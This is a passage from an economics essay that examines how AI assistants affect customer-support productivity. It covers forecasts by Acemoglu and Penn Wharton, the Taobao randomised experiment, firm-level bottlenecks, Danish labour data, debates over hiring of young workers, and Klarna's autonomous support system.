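The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the study for a prominent forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. He applies Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. If tasks worth 5 percent of GDP became 10 percent cheaper, the gain would be 0.5 percent.

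| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects within ten years | 19.9% exposed × 23% profitable to automate | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saving on those tasks | average of 14% and 40% | 27% |
| Total cost saving, since labour is about 53% of the cost | 27% × 0.53 | 14.4% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

The 14 percent in the second row comes from the support study, and the 40 percent is the reduction in writing time that Noy and Zhang found. The result is a rise of at most 0.66 percent in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his figure to 0.53 percent.

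The 14 percent is the increase in issues resolved per hour, which means an agent needs about 12 percent less time for each issue. Using 12 percent as the cost saving instead of 14 lowers the forecast only from 0.66 to 0.64 percent. The highest of the estimates for a staggered rollout, a gain of 29 percent, would raise it only to 0.77 percent. The forecast depends much more on the 4.6 percent, which has nothing to do with customer support.

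Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with different inputs. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the Penn Wharton forecasters assume that AI could affect about 10 percent of US GDP in the short run and 15 percent over two decades. They put labour cost savings at 25 percent now and up to 40 percent later. In Acemoglu's formula, with his adjustment for labour's share of costs, those inputs would give a gain of about 1.3 percent at first and 3.2 percent later. The initial 1.3 percent gain is twice Acemoglu's estimate, although the assumed saving per task is slightly lower.

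Other critics object to the framework itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research and development. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make advances by spending money on computing.

This objection has more support now than it did in 2024. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their examples include protein research, AI research itself and the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An estimate from support chats can't help measure this effect.

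Forecasts still vary widely. Anthropic, which develops AI models and so has an interest in the subject, describes a modest scenario in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It considers this only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In its "substantial" scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher.

### The randomised experiment at Alibaba

The closest later test of the support study is an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. In *Generative AI in Action*, Xiao Ni and colleagues report on this experiment, in which agents were selected at random, rather than by managers, to receive an AI tool. Random assignment removes the main doubt about the earlier estimate.

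The agents dealt with refunds, exchanges and other problems after a purchase. Customers first talked to a chatbot and reached an agent only if the chatbot did not solve the problem. For four weeks from January 23, 2024, Alibaba gave the tool to a random 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. At the start of each chat, the tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's issue and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

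| Outcome | Effect of having access | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same issue within three days | no effect | no effect |

The middle column is the right comparison for the support study, which also measured the effect of access. Taobao agents used the suggestions in fewer than 30 percent of their chats, and 18 percent of those with access never used them.

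The experiment confirms that suggestions make agents faster, but they shortened chats by only 1.1 percent, compared with 9 percent in the support study. A Taobao chat lasted about eight minutes, so this saved roughly six seconds. The difference is not surprising, because the tool helped only in the opening stage and much of the remaining time went on steps such as getting approval from sellers. Diagnosing a payroll problem in business software leaves more room for help. Ni and colleagues do not use resolutions per hour as a main outcome, so the experiment does not directly test the support study's 15 percent estimate.

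The Alibaba study also adds a better measure of quality, the share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days. That share was 38 percent, and the tool did not change it, although customers gave slightly higher ratings. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, and those rules did not change. With the tool, agents explained the same solutions faster and more pleasantly.

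As in the support study, weaker agents benefited most. For the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, chats became 5.9 percent shorter and ratings rose by 0.81 points. For the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and the share of customers who came back rose by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the tool disrupted how top agents handled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent about 24 percent more time away from each chat, though this estimate is only weakly significant.

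The changes in ratings for the top and bottom groups look too large. By this estimate, using the tool in every chat would lower a top agent's rating by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for a few suggested messages at the start. Unless the regression lets each group change differently over time, mean reversion could explain part of these changes, because the researchers ranked agents by just four weeks of ratings and customers rated only about 15 percent of chats. The increase in repeat contacts is better evidence of a loss in quality, because the researchers did not use it to rank agents.

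In *Engaging customers with AI in online chats*, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) report another randomised experiment with suggested replies. According to the summary in *Generative AI in Action*, agents responded faster, customers' messages became more positive, and less experienced agents gained more. The effects varied with what the customer wanted and whether they had already dealt with a chatbot. Three field studies of support chats therefore agree on the direction of the effect and on who gains most, but there is no common figure for its size.

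### Why firms and economies may gain less

A worker's extra output helps a firm only if the rest of the firm can use it. Chen and Stratton examined this in software development in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms.

The amount of code written rose 12 percent with assistants that suggest code, but this increase was not statistically significant. It rose 30 percent with autonomous AI systems, which can complete longer tasks with little supervision. These systems also raised the number of pull requests, packages of code that programmers submit for colleagues to check, by 23 percent. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the researchers can rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

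Autonomous AI systems sped up coding, but code review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted the systems, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed changes.

Customer support is less prone to this problem, since the same agent usually handles a chat from the first message to the solution. A resolved issue is also much closer to a finished product than a block of code. But an agent who works faster saves the company money only if there are more customers to help or the company pays for fewer hours. The gain per agent also leaves out the cost of the assistant and of training time.

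The gains are smaller still across the whole labour market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that Danish users of AI chatbots saved an average of 3 percent of their time. A later version with more data, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbot users had not gained or lost earnings or hours compared with similar workers. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, and there was no significant effect in any of the occupations.

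The tools may still have been useful. Most users (85 percent) reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output. A worker can become more productive without earning more or working fewer hours, so the Danish records do not test the 15 percent estimate. They show that any such gains had not raised pay by the end of 2024.

Limited use is another reason. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption in the United States as "widespread but shallow", because in most of the occupations and tasks where generative AI has spread, fewer than half of workers use it. If 40 percent of the people in an occupation use AI for a third of their work and get 15 percent more done in that third, the occupation's output rises by only 2 percent.

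Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the US economy. They judge that the effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

### What 12 percent fewer hours would mean

The support study has no data on wages, hiring standards or the total number of agents the company needed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer only a rough calculation that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer worker-hours. If output per hour rises by 13.8 percent, as in the working paper, the same work takes 1/1.138 = 0.879 of the original time.

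The later figure of 15 percent would make the reduction 13 percent. The gain weighted by each agent's number of chats is about 10 percent. This weighted figure is better suited to calculating total workload, and it gives a reduction of about 9 percent.

These figures assume that every agent has the assistant and that demand for support stays fixed. If customers brought 13.8 percent more issues, the company would need as many hours as before. The researchers think demand could rise, because many people avoid contacting support when they expect a long wait and poor service. They also mention new work for agents, such as reviewing the AI's suggestions.

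Agents may not keep much of the gain either. Managers believed that some agents had earned higher bonuses with the assistant, but companies commonly raise their targets when too many people meet them.

If demand stayed fixed, the company would hardly need to dismiss anyone. In an industry where 60 percent of agents leave each year, it could cut hours by 12 percent in about three months by not replacing those who left, so the cut would affect people it would otherwise have hired.

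### Novices gain, but companies hire fewer young workers

Hiring of young workers has weakened in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In the most exposed occupations, which include customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The 16 percent estimate controls for shocks that affected everyone at a firm.

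An update from August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the gap at 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Both figures use a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Most of the change came from reduced hiring.

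Companies can hire fewer beginners even though AI helps beginners most. The support study measures what an agent produces once hired, while the payroll data show how many people firms employ. With the assistant, output rose by 36 percent among the weakest fifth of agents. At that rate, 74 of them could do the work that 100 did without it. Each agent becomes more valuable to the company, but the company needs fewer agents unless demand grows.

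The two studies also cover different people. A novice in the support study is someone new to the job, of any age, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so a US payroll data set would not include them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the declines in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Human agents remained responsible for every message in the support study, so its assistant is closer to the AI that complements workers.

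One of their explanations is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. They suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, such as textbook material, but that knowledge gained through experience is harder to copy. In the support study, the assistant was thought to have learned that kind of knowledge from the chats of top performers. If it did, older workers may not stay protected in jobs where software records everything they do.

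In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet dispute that AI caused the decline. They point out that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve had just begun to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Information, finance and professional services, which react strongly to interest rates, employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations but less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed.

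They add that a narrow age group shrinks quickly whenever hiring stops. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members as the oldest turn 26. This explains why young workers are hit first, but the argument relies on interest rates to explain why hiring fell more in some occupations than in others. Google sells AI products, so it has a stake in the answer, but the job postings are hard to explain if ChatGPT caused the whole decline.

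In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not adequately explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August update adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to show causation.

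The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard is a more direct test. It found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their employment more than other firms. Something other than a firm's own use of chatbots probably caused the decline, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024. The data end too early to show the effects of more autonomous systems.

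### From suggested replies to autonomous AI systems

Companies now use generative AI to handle whole conversations as well as to suggest replies, with only some conversations passed on to a human agent. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI system had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it equated with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025, however, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again.

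Klarna's figures come from its own announcement and have no control group. They also show why resolutions per hour is a poor measure once software takes over part of the work. Suppose a support centre receives 1,000 chats and each agent resolves 2.4 an hour, so the work takes 417 agent-hours. An autonomous AI system then handles the 600 easiest chats. The remaining 400 are harder, so each agent resolves only 1.8 an hour and the work takes 222 agent-hours. Each agent appears 25 percent less productive, although the centre needs only a little more than half as many hours of human work.

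For a system that answers customers itself, the important figures are the share of customers whose problem it solves, how many of them come back, and what happens to those it passes on. At Taobao, more than a third of customers returned within three days even after talking to a human agent, so not every closed chat should be counted as a solved problem. The 15 percent gain in the support study can't be used to predict any of these figures, because it measures how much faster people work when they still answer customers themselves.
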